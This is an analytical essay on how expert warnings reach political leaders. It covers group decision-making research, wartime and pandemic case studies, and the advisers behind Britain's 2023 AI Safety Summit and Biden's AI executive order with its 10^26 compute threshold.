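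*Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, provides some of the best support for procedural reform. They used historians' accounts of decisions that Janis had written about, and sorted a standard set of statements to describe how each group had worked. The historians mostly agreed with Janis about which groups had gone wrong. Faults in organisation and procedure predicted groupthink, such as a leader who was not impartial or the lack of an orderly way to compare options. Close-knit groups and outside threats did not predict it, though Janis had partly blamed them. These results are encouraging because a government can change its procedures more easily than it can avoid crises.

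This evidence is weaker because historians know how the decisions turned out. If an invasion failed, they look for signs of bad planning and can nearly always find some. The study therefore cannot fully separate bad procedures from bad luck.

Experiments avoid that problem, and their results are less encouraging. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which group discussion did not significantly reduce hawkish biases. These included reactive devaluation (thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it) and the tendency to gamble to avoid a certain loss. It made little difference whether a group had a leader or decided as equals. Diverse groups did about as badly as groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

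These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Kertzer experiments tested for shared biases, while the filtering that Stevens described withheld information that somebody already had. If everyone in a group shares a bias, discussion gives nobody a reason to question it, and changing the chain of command will not help. Procedures have a better chance when one person knows something the others do not. A government that adopts multiple advocacy should therefore expect to hear about more of the relevant research, but may still misjudge it.

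### When there are too many opinions

Consulting widely can also stop a government from deciding at all. Some executives whom Kelman and colleagues interviewed worried about "paralysis by analysis". Paul Kowert argued in *Groupthink or Deadlock* (2002) that the danger depends on the leader. Some presidents, such as Eisenhower, like conflicting advice and risk groupthink if their staff present an agreed view. Others, such as Reagan, prefer orderly recommendations. If their advisers argue in front of them, they may put off the decision and leave lower-ranking officials to make policy.

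One critic agreed with Kowert that no single system suits every president, and thought it would be pointless to set up multiple advocacy around someone like Nixon. But he found the evidence suspiciously neat. Kowert studied only two presidents, every case fitted his theory, and he did not rule out other reasons why the presidents changed their minds or failed to.

Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, describe the opposite of groupthink, which they call polythink: members of a group disagree so much about the problem and the solution that they cannot reach a coherent decision. Members leak against one another and describe the options in ways that favour the one they prefer. They may settle for a compromise that nobody thinks is best. In 2009, for example, Barack Obama chose to withdraw from Iraq in 19 months, when he had promised 16 and some commanders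 wanted 23.

A compromise like that can be reasonable, because when nobody knows the best date, choosing one near the middle limits how far off it can be. Mintz and Wayne's account is also hard to test, because both groupthink and polythink can lead a group to consider too few options. They suggest that good decisions usually lie between the two, but a president would find it hard to tell in advance how much disagreement is enough.

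Their other main example, which matters more for warnings, is the Obama administration's Iran policy in 2009. They argue that Obama's advisers could not agree on a new approach, so the administration continued the existing policy of containment. Deadlock favours whatever a government is already doing, and someone who warns of a new danger is usually asking it to do something else. For that person, a divided group of advisers can be as bad as a united group that disagrees with the warning. The neutral manager in George's scheme therefore needs the authority to end the advisers' debate as well as start it.

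Presidents often lose patience with these procedures. Pfiffner cites research by William Newmann, who found that most presidents start with a fairly formal process and eventually narrow it to a few trusted advisers. If an expert's warning takes years to become convincing, the president may by then be listening only to those few advisers.

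## Four scientific models that reached leaders through confidants

Scientists with an urgent message have sometimes bypassed slow official channels by going through someone the leader already trusted. They did this over nuclear fission in 1939, over American plans for pandemic influenza in 2005, and to some extent over Covid-19 in Britain in March 2020. In Britain's 1942 debate about bombing German cities, the scientist was himself the prime minister's confidant. Each message rested on a model, an explicit account of how one thing would lead to another. All except the bombing model were risk models, which set out how a harm could happen, how likely each step is and what would change the odds.

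### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1941

By early 1939 physicists knew that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it and release more neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in New York, thought that in a large enough mass of uranium those neutrons would split further atoms, and that this chain reaction might power a bomb. He and two other Hungarian-born physicists, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, worried that Germany would get uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. According to the Library of Congress (2020), they went to Albert Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium. Around the same time Szilard spoke to Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Franklin Roosevelt. Sachs suggested that Einstein should warn the president as well.

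Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August. Lawrence Bush (2015) recounts in *October 11* that the letter warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. It added that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. It also suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps without an official post, to keep in touch with the physicists.

Sachs had worked in Roosevelt's administration and advised him, according to DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, but he did not get to deliver the letter until 11 October, ten weeks after its date. Roosevelt was busy with the war in Europe. Szilard and his colleagues saw the delay as a sign that Roosevelt did not take the threat seriously, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

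Sachs brought the letter, a memo by Szilard and his own 800-word summary. According to The Spokesman-Review, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted to see that "the Nazis don't blow us up", and told his military aide that this required action. Roosevelt had understood the stakes, but his reply left out how little anyone knew. Two weeks later, in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilard (1939) told the government's new uranium committee that a chain reaction might take about 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide, but that nobody could yet forecast whether it would work. The physicists needed money for an experiment to find out whether the danger was real, which is harder to convey in one sentence than a Nazi threat.

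They got very little. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), Roosevelt wrote that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the army and navy. *Einstein to Roosevelt, August 2, 1939* (2015) reports that the board approved only $6,000, to buy graphite. Sachs wrote again the following March, and Roosevelt arranged another meeting in a reply held by the UC San Diego Library.

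Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, was more successful in June 1940. He wanted a national body through which civilian scientists would develop weapons. Bush admired Roosevelt's Republican predecessor, Herbert Hoover, and had no obvious way to reach Roosevelt. Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 8* (2015) recounts that he therefore approached Frederic Delano, a Carnegie trustee and Roosevelt's uncle, and that this led to a meeting with Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. Bush also cleared the plan with the armed forces and the government's science agencies before he saw the president, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 12 June he showed Roosevelt one page of four short paragraphs, and OSTI records that Roosevelt approved it after ten minutes. Bush later agreed with critics who called this an end run around the established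 channels.

Hopkins's support helped, and so did the timing, because France was about to fall. Bush's request was also easy to grant, because Roosevelt could approve a committee with Bush in charge without understanding any physics. Sachs, by contrast, had brought Roosevelt a warning and left him to work out who should deal with it.

Bush's committee soon took over the uranium work, according to the Nuclear Museum, but fission did not become a priority for more than a year. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to press ahead, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). That December the physicist Ernest Lawrence alone got $400,000 for his method of separating uranium, according to OSTI. This was more than sixty times the first grant. By then the British MAUD committee had calculated that a bomb might need only about 25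 pounds of the rare isotope uranium-235, light enough for an aircraft to carry. The Einstein letter, which the Nuclear Museum calls vital, got the government started, but the two-year gap that followed suggests that the British calculation mattered at least as much to the decision to build a bomb.

Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible. A team in Chicago produced one in December 1942, using roughly three times as much graphite as he had estimated. Germany never came close to building a bomb, so the fear that drove the effort was exaggerated, but nobody in Washington could have known that in 1939.

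### The bombing of German cities, 1942

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, had been a friend of Winston Churchill since the early 1920s. When Churchill became prime minister, he kept Lindemann's statistical branch as an independent office outside the normal government machinery, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *LINDEMANN, Ferderick Alexander Vol2*. The branch had started at the Admiralty, where its jobs included reading cabinet papers on economic matters and suggesting points Churchill might take up. So Cherwell was used to checking other people's figures for Churchill, but no similar office checked Cherwell's own figures.

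In a paper of 30 March 1942, Cherwell estimated what bombing could do to Germany. German raids on British towns suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A new bomber would carry three tons on each of about fourteen flights before it was lost, or about 40 tons in total. Factories were due to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their total load, or 200,000 tons, fell on the built-up areas of Germany's 58 largest towns, it would make 20 to 40 million people homeless, though only about 22 million lived there. Cherwell had little doubt that homelessness on this scale would break the spirit of the people.

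Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, modest errors can compound. If four of the inputs are each 50% too high, the answer is about five times what it should be. Cherwell also assumed that crews with modern equipment would easily find and hit the towns, even though a study he had asked for in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

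The claim about morale had even less evidence behind it. Cherwell wrote that people in Hull had shown signs of strain after German raids. Nine days later, the researchers studying Hull and Birmingham for the government completed their report, which found no breakdown of morale in either city.

Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had championed radar before the war, thought factories would deliver only 7,000 bombers and only a quarter of the bombs, about 50,000 tons, would hit built-up areas. By Cherwell's rule, that would make 5 to 10 million people homeless, a terrible number, but far fewer than lived in the towns. Patrick Blackett, who led the navy's research on operations, thought Cherwell's estimate was about six times too high.

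C. P. Snow, a novelist and former civil servant, made the quarrel famous in lectures in 1960 as the story of a court favourite who overruled better scientists. The documents are more complicated than his account. Tizard did not disagree with the bombing policy but thought it would succeed only on a much larger scale, according to the Zuckerman Archive's *Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard*. The archive also records a separate minute in which he told Cherwell that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. Cherwell replied that even Tizard's low figures would mean catastrophe for Germany, according to the archive's *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*. This did not answer Tizard's question of whether the damage would be decisive, because a catastrophe for the people living there might still not end the war.

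Cherwell also had support from people who did not depend on him. An air force officer compared Cherwell's estimate of the bombs required with one by Arthur Tedder, a senior commander, and found only slight differences, according to the Zuckerman Archive's *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*. The Zuckerman Archive's *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42* records that Sinclair, the air minister, called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing", provided that Britain could build enough bombers. But Calvert's argument implies that this agreement was weak evidence, because the officer and Sinclair both belonged to the service that would get the bombers.

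Historians doubt that the paper decided the policy, mainly because of the dates. The air force had received a directive in February to attack the morale of German civilians. According to an official history published by the Government of Canada, 234 aircraft attacked the old port of Lübeck, which the directive had listed as a possible target, on the night of 28 March, two days before Cherwell signed his paper. The air force's commander had wanted a dramatic demonstration of what area bombing could do. The paper probably mattered more in the argument over resources, because it gave Churchill a number to weigh against the navy's case for using some of the same aircraft to protect convoys. The government asked a judge, John Singleton, to review what bombing could achieve. His report in May was cautious, but the campaign went on.

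After the war, American investigators estimated that bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless. Britain's Bomber Command had dropped more than 400,000 tons of bombs on German towns, twice as much as Cherwell's calculation required. That is fewer than 20 people per ton instead of the 100 to 200 he had predicted, which fits Snow's statement that Cherwell's estimate was ten times too high. Some of the gap arose because later bombs fell on streets already in ruins. The British survey concluded that the attempt to break civilian morale had failed.

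### Pandemic influenza in the United States, 2005 to 2007

In 2005, American plans for an influenza pandemic depended on vaccines and antiviral drugs. A vaccine against a new strain would take six to nine months to produce, and the government had enough of the main drug for 2.3 million people. *Pandemic Influenza and Complex Adaptive System of Systems (CASoS) Engineering* (Glass, 2009) describes how a simulation helped change those plans. Robert Glass worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, where his group modelled how failures spread through power grids and payment systems. His daughter Laura, in her first year of high school, had adapted the group's software for a science fair project on influenza.

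The model represented a town of 10,000 people joined by links along which the virus could pass. Laura Glass asked parents, pupils and others which groups they belonged to and how often they met. A typical teenager in the model took six classes and was linked to four classmates in each. With one contact a day along each link, the teenager had 24 contacts a day at school, compared with about one a day with people met at random across the town.

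When Robert Glass closed the schools in the model, the epidemic got worse if the pupils gathered at the mall instead. If they mostly stayed at home, a virus like the one that caused the 1957–58 pandemic died out. Even a virus as infectious as the 1918 strain might be controllable, but only if everybody complied. Adults could go to work as usual. The age pattern of infections in the model matched that of the 1957–58 pandemic.

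That match was reassuring, but the result depended a good deal on the assumptions. In the model, children had many contacts at school and were twice as likely as adults to pass the virus on, so schools were bound to matter. Later work by Glass and Victoria Davey, an official at the Department of Veterans Affairs, found that the best strategy stayed the same without the assumption that children were more likely to pass the virus on. It also showed that against a virus like that of 1918, adults would have to cut their contacts too, so the early message that business could carry on as usual was too hopeful.

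Glass first tried the proper channels. On 31 October 2005, Sandia was asked to help brief the homeland security secretary for a cabinet exercise at the White House, and Glass put his results into two reports. The reports were submitted with many other recommendations, and the exercise, on 10 December, dealt mainly with how the virus would enter and cross the country. The journal *Science* then rejected his paper within two weeks, and the well-known modellers he wrote to did not reply.

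The report eventually reached the White House through Craig Hymes, a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs whom Laura had met at her aunt's house in Washington. Glass sent it to Hymes, who forwarded it to nine colleagues. Two replied that day, including Carter Mecher, who was helping to write the White House's pandemic plan. Mecher passed it to Richard Hatchett, who led the writing team, and it then reached Rajeev Venkayya, the president's special assistant for biodefence. None of these people was a close friend of the president, but Venkayya's team was responsible for writing the policy, and that was probably more useful than friendship.

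Little was lost along the way because the team took its questions back to Glass. For three weeks they asked him how the results would change with different social networks, a more infectious virus or poor compliance, and whether any past epidemic supported the idea. He often changed the model and ran it overnight. A four-hour meeting followed. In most of the filtering that Stevens saw in Whitehall, by contrast, the researchers were not there to answer questions.

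The White House team also had others check the work. Several independent groups of modellers tested combinations of measures. In October 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, heard the evidence and supported the strategy as an interim policy. Glass's main paper came out that November, according to a list kept by Sandia National Laboratories, after officials had been using the results for most of a year. On 1 February 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidance that included closing schools early in a severe pandemic.

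The story of a schoolgirl's project reaching the White House is true, but it makes the work sound more solitary than it was. Researchers at three national laboratories had been studying for several years how a pandemic would affect the country (Sandia Lab News, 2020). Glass's memory is also unreliable in places. He writes that the cabinet exercise led to President George W. Bush's request for $7.1 billion, most of it for vaccines and drugs, but Bush announced the request on 1 November, more than a month before the exercise.

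Mecher and Hatchett met scepticism when they presented the plan, according to ABS-CBN's *The untold story of the birth of social distancing* (2020). Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and three colleagues argued in 2006 that there was hardly any historical evidence for such measures. They thought models could not supply that evidence, that communities cope best with an epidemic when normal life goes on as far as possible, and that long school closures would fall hardest on parents who could not stay at home.

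Hatchett and Mecher responded in 2007 with a study of seventeen American cities in the 1918 pandemic, which they wrote with the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch. Cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about half as high as the others. The difference in total deaths was smaller and less certain, and cities that acted early may have differed in other ways. The study addressed part of Henderson's objection, but it came from two of the policy's main supporters and appeared after the CDC had published its guidance.

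Later pandemics have not settled whether the model was right. The 2009 influenza pandemic was mild, and within days the CDC withdrew its advice to close schools. Governments around the world closed schools in 2020, but Covid-19, unlike influenza, did not spread mainly through children. The model's central result did not simply carry over to a different virus, and Glass had never said it would.

### Britain in March 2020

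Britain had an official route for scientific warnings, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired it and took its conclusions to ministers. SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, and its modelling subgroup compared the work of several universities.

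The best-known model came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Their report of 16 March estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything. If 81 per cent of roughly 66 million people catch a virus that kills 0.9 per cent of those infected, nearly half a million die. The team also estimated that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding the elderly would only halve the deaths, and that the need for intensive care would still be at least eight times what hospitals could supply. On these figures, the government's existing policy of slowing the spread of the virus would not be enough.

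The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* says all four governments in the UK already knew the most alarming part of this, that up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. In the report, the chair calls February "a lost month". The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that a witness told the Inquiry officials had understood the scientists' warnings in February, even where the minutes did not show it. So the delay can't have come mainly from a failure to get the numbers to government.

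Part of the trouble was that ministers gave the scientists no clear objectives, and the scientists guessed at what was politically possible. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second volume of the Inquiry's full report, quotes John Edmunds, one of the modellers. He said the group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that such radical measures were acceptable. Nobody had told the experts to leave this work out, as was also the case with the sentencing research in Whitehall. As a result of the delay, ministers had little analysis of the option they ended up choosing.

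SAGE's minutes recorded a consensus, omitted minority views and only sometimes stated how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, thought this gave ministers too narrow a set of options. Whitty replied that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, made the best argument for consensus. He said that a prime minister who hears several opinions will ask the chief advisers which one to believe, and will then be relying on one person's view. Hallett sided mostly with Van-Tam but wanted future minutes to explain any uncertainty. Reaching consensus added two days at most, according to one of the subgroup's chairs, so it explains little of the delay.

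The consensus may also have been narrower than it looked. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to choose experts who were already known, and one member complained that modellers from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling group.

A second route into Downing Street was through Ben Warner, a data scientist who worked for the prime minister, Boris Johnson. On 10 March Ferguson emailed Warner a paper on the timing of restrictions and was very keen that Johnson should see it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023). Warner had come to Downing Street through Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, and sat in on SAGE meetings. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates.

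The next day, a Saturday, Cummings and Ben Warner went through the problem with Johnson in his office. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* lists the others Cummings remembered in the room, mostly political staff and private secretaries, plus Ben's brother Marc, who ran the AI company Faculty. Neither Vallance nor Whitty is on the list. A graph on a whiteboard showed more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors if the virus spread unchecked. On Sunday, according to the Saudi Gazette, Cummings messaged Johnson that Vallance supported a plan to do whatever would stop the health service collapsing.

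SAGE's modellers already knew almost everything on the whiteboard, but Cummings and Warner used it to change the question from how to get through an epidemic that most people would catch to when the hospitals would fill up. That made the existing plan look impossible. They could change the question because Warner understood the models and Cummings had Johnson's attention for a whole weekend.

Johnson advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on Monday 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Vallance and many of the modellers were changing their minds over the same few days, as evidence came in from hospitals and Italy. Johnson might therefore have reached the same decision within days without the whiteboards, although Cummings credits the confidants with the change in policy.

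The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It added that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. Delay was so harmful because the epidemic was growing exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, they grow fourfold in a week and sixteenfold in a fortnight. In July 2020, four months after the lockdown began, Vallance wrote in his notes that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times", so Johnson probably did not have a firm grasp of it in March either.

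The figure of 23,000 should be treated with some caution because it comes from modelling by Ferguson's own team. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson complained that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). Heneghan is not neutral either, since he was one of the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted in September 2020 before deciding against an early second lockdown. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but with infections growing that fast, acting a week earlier would very probably have saved many lives.

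The actual death toll can't show whether the estimate of 510,000 deaths was right, because the estimate assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, and people did. Hallett found that ministers often mistook such scenarios for forecasts. The government used worst-case scenarios to justify its second lockdown that autumn, and when events turned out differently, the press and some politicians blamed the modellers.

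People still disagree about who was most at fault. Cummings said in a statement reported by the BBC that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing". The Institute for Government notes that the Inquiry did find scientists, including Vallance, wrong to advise against an early lockdown. GO-Science (2024), the government office that supports SAGE, told the Inquiry not to focus too narrowly on the first weeks, because the advice became more precise as data arrived. That is fair to the scientists, but a warning system has to work in the first weeks, when data are scarce. The Inquiry also blamed Cummings and Johnson for most of the toxic culture in Downing Street, which made advice and decisions worse, according to *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025). A confidant who speeds up one decision can also make it harder for other people to be heard on later ones.

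### Access, speed and accuracy

Confidants clearly sped things up. Hopkins helped Bush get an answer in ten minutes, and Hymes achieved in a day what Glass had failed to achieve through a cabinet briefing and a leading journal. But Sachs got a friendly hearing from Roosevelt himself and came away with a committee that spent $6,000. He had no specific proposal that the president could approve on the spot, and no organisation ready to carry one out.

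Advisers' access to leaders also had no connection with the accuracy of their models. Cherwell was closer to his leader than any of the other advisers in these cases, and his figures were the least accurate. His paper was also the easiest to understand, which is what Sinclair liked about it. A busy minister could follow its short multiplication and might feel that he had checked it, but the errors were in the inputs, which he could not check.

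Outsiders had very different opportunities to test each model before the decision. Glass's simulation went through a year of questions, rival models and an expert review, and the resulting guidance was more careful than his first report. The White House had time for this because no pandemic had started. Tizard and Blackett found the main faults in Cherwell's paper within about three weeks, but Cherwell himself answered them, and the bombers were already flying. In March 2020 a thorough review would have taken longer than the government could wait. The British modellers might have done the work in February if someone had asked them what a lockdown would achieve.

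Four cases cannot show how much difference a confidant makes, especially since people remember them for their drama. Suppose leaders acted on five of 50 warnings carried by confidants and 50 of 500 sent through official channels. The success rate would be 10 per cent either way. A historian who had collected only the five stories about confidants would think that a warning's success depended entirely on knowing the right person.

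Ignored warnings rarely leave such good records. The 1977 carbon dioxide memo survives because it reached a president, whose staff kept his papers. Glass wrote down his three failures only because his fourth attempt succeeded. A modeller whose daughter had not met a helpful doctor would have had no reason to publish an account. False alarms that nobody heard leave even less trace, because no disaster follows for historians to write about. The surviving stories therefore probably make scientists who warn of disaster look right more often than they are, and leaders who ignore them look more foolish than they are.

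## How AI risk became a priority in Britain and under President Biden

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that mentioned the risk of catastrophe only briefly and treated it as improbable. Seven months later Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, hosted an international summit on that risk. Over the same months President Biden's government moved from non-binding principles on AI and civil rights to an order requiring AI companies to report to the government. A handful of advisers worked on each change. Several have since described their own roles to reporters, usually in flattering terms, so it matters which parts of the story are supported by documents.

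### Sunak's circle

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce, modelled on the unit that had bought the country's Covid-19 vaccines. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for speculative research, helped design it, according to a profile in TIME. Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. Britain had procedures for talking to other governments but none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic, and he thought he could fill that gap.

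On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the cabinet room. According to Downing Street's published summary, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak surprised his guests by turning from the economy to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

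The dates do not quite fit, because the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that declaration on 30 May. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people may have mixed up what he asked in May with what he asked later. Downing Street's summary supports the claim that catastrophe came up at the meeting, but not the claim that Sunak raised it.

Sunak announced the summit in June, on a visit to Washington. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. His staff were still working out what that meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and having these amounts to having a copy of the model. The companies refused, and officials later conceded in private that they should not have asked, because they could run the tests they wanted through an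 ordinary chat interface.

As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests, so that their staff could not watch them and adjust a model to pass. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of their questions, for example by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair, reporting to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, had urged the government to have the taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister and to dissolve the AI Council, an older group of outside experts. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI companies, but in an April essay in the Financial Times he had called for the race to build "God-like AI" to slow down. By Calvert's argument, a warning from an AI investor may have impressed Sunak more than one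 from a habitual critic.

Two less well-known people worked inside Downing Street. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Michael Gove, became Sunak's adviser on AI. Ollie Ilott led the civil servants who handled domestic policy in the Prime Minister's private office, before running the AI Safety Institute, the permanent body that grew out of the taskforce. Both saw far more of Sunak's daily business than Hogarth did, but there is little public record of what they told him.

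DIGIT reported that Sunak appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, as his representatives for the summit. The choice of representatives probably affected what the summit was about. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the government precisely defined the summit's scope as the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models. Before the summit, the Institute for Government noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks. The agenda included little on problems such as biased hiring software.

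The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The companies' promise of early access went further than the declaration, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found it short on detail. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* mocked Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk but judged the summit a very good idea and well executed.

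The documents show who held which post and when Sunak's public position changed, but not who changed his mind. Although Clifford and Hogarth clearly shaped the taskforce and the summit, Sunak might have become worried without either of them, since newspapers were reporting many similar warnings by May.

### Biden's advisers

Before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, two parts of Biden's government had already defined AI as two different problems, neither of which had much to do with people losing control of an AI system. On 4 October, the White House science office published its non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had made the case for this approach in a September speech,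 saying that America should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

In early 2023 Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, assigned the development of an AI strategy to Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff who had worked on Democratic domestic policy since the 1990s. That spring Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and a well-known critic of social media, to the White House with two colleagues. According to a magazine profile, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Reed was starting to think people might not be alarmed enough.

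Biden seems to have asked many questions himself. He pressed technology executives and campaigners on what AI could do, and his cabinet discussed it at two meetings, according to Fortune (2023). His council of science advisers, co-chaired by Arati Prabhakar, the physicist who directed the White House science office, also discussed it. Reed said in an interview that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The half-hour meeting scheduled for 26 October 2023 to finish the order lasted 70 minutes.

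Reed was promoting the order when he gave that interview, so he had good reason to make the president sound engaged. The examples he chose are more informative than his account of the president's interest. You need no expertise to understand a fake photograph of your own dog, but you learn little from it about whether a future system could help someone make a virus.

Biden also consulted Barack Obama, a confidant with no post in his administration. The two discussed AI by telephone in June, and Biden then asked Obama to work with White House staff. Obama kept in regular touch with Zients, Reed and Sullivan until the autumn, according to NBC News. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), published by ABC News, gives much the same account. Both reports rely on aides, who wanted the two presidents to appear united, and neither report identifies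 any part of the order that Obama changed.

Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, knew the technical side best. In 2020, while at Georgetown University, he had written a guide for policymakers that described modern AI as a product of algorithms, data and computing power. The guide explained how export controls on chips could affect computing power.

The order that Biden signed on 30 October combined all these concerns. Three months later, when Reed convened officials from across the government to check on progress, the White House (2024) summarised the order as covering safety, privacy, civil rights, workers, competition and American leadership. Pirate Wires, a publication critical of the administration, described Biden's team as "perpetually of two minds about the AI industry". That fairly describes the order, which had several groups of authors, but combining their concerns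 also gave each group a reason to support the whole.

### What 10²⁶ was meant to stand for

The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications, to tell the government. The company also had to report how it protected the model's weights from theft and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

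Officials wanted to know about dangerous models, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. A company does know roughly how much computing it will use before it trains a model. Researchers had found that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, so officials used the amount of computing as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger.

A model's training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. The developers of the models below published the figures.

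| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, but outside researchers estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ was therefore about five times higher, and probably above every model then on sale. Reaching it would have taken about 116 days on 25,000 of the best chips of 2023, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. In effect, the threshold applied to the next generation of models. It is less clear who chose it, or why they chose 10²⁶ rather than, say, 3 × 10²⁵. The European Union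 later settled on 10²⁵ for a similar purpose.

Critics thought the threshold was a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The table gives this some support, since DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most standard tests with less than a tenth of the computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in one year would take an eighth as many two years later, far below the threshold. Developers also learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

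Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. They thought a regulator should decide which models to examine based on the computing power used to train them, and then use tests to decide what to do about those models. Biden's executive order mostly worked this way, since crossing the threshold only triggered a reporting requirement. The order also told the commerce secretary to keep the threshold's definition up to date.

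The number, 10²⁶, could pass from researchers to lawyers to companies without anyone misunderstanding it, and a company could check whether it applied. But an official who had heard only the number would not have known why anyone should worry about a model that size, or when the figure would be out of date, and so could not have updated it sensibly.

### What Sullivan believed when he left

Three days before leaving office in January 2025, Sullivan telephoned two journalists with a warning, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. He told them the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. The dangers he listed were extremely powerful weapons in many more hands, mass unemployment and a flood of misinformation. He was also struck that private companies controlled AI, whereas governments had controlled nuclear weapons from the start.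 He thought companies and governments would need a new kind of relationship, but did not claim to know what it should look like.

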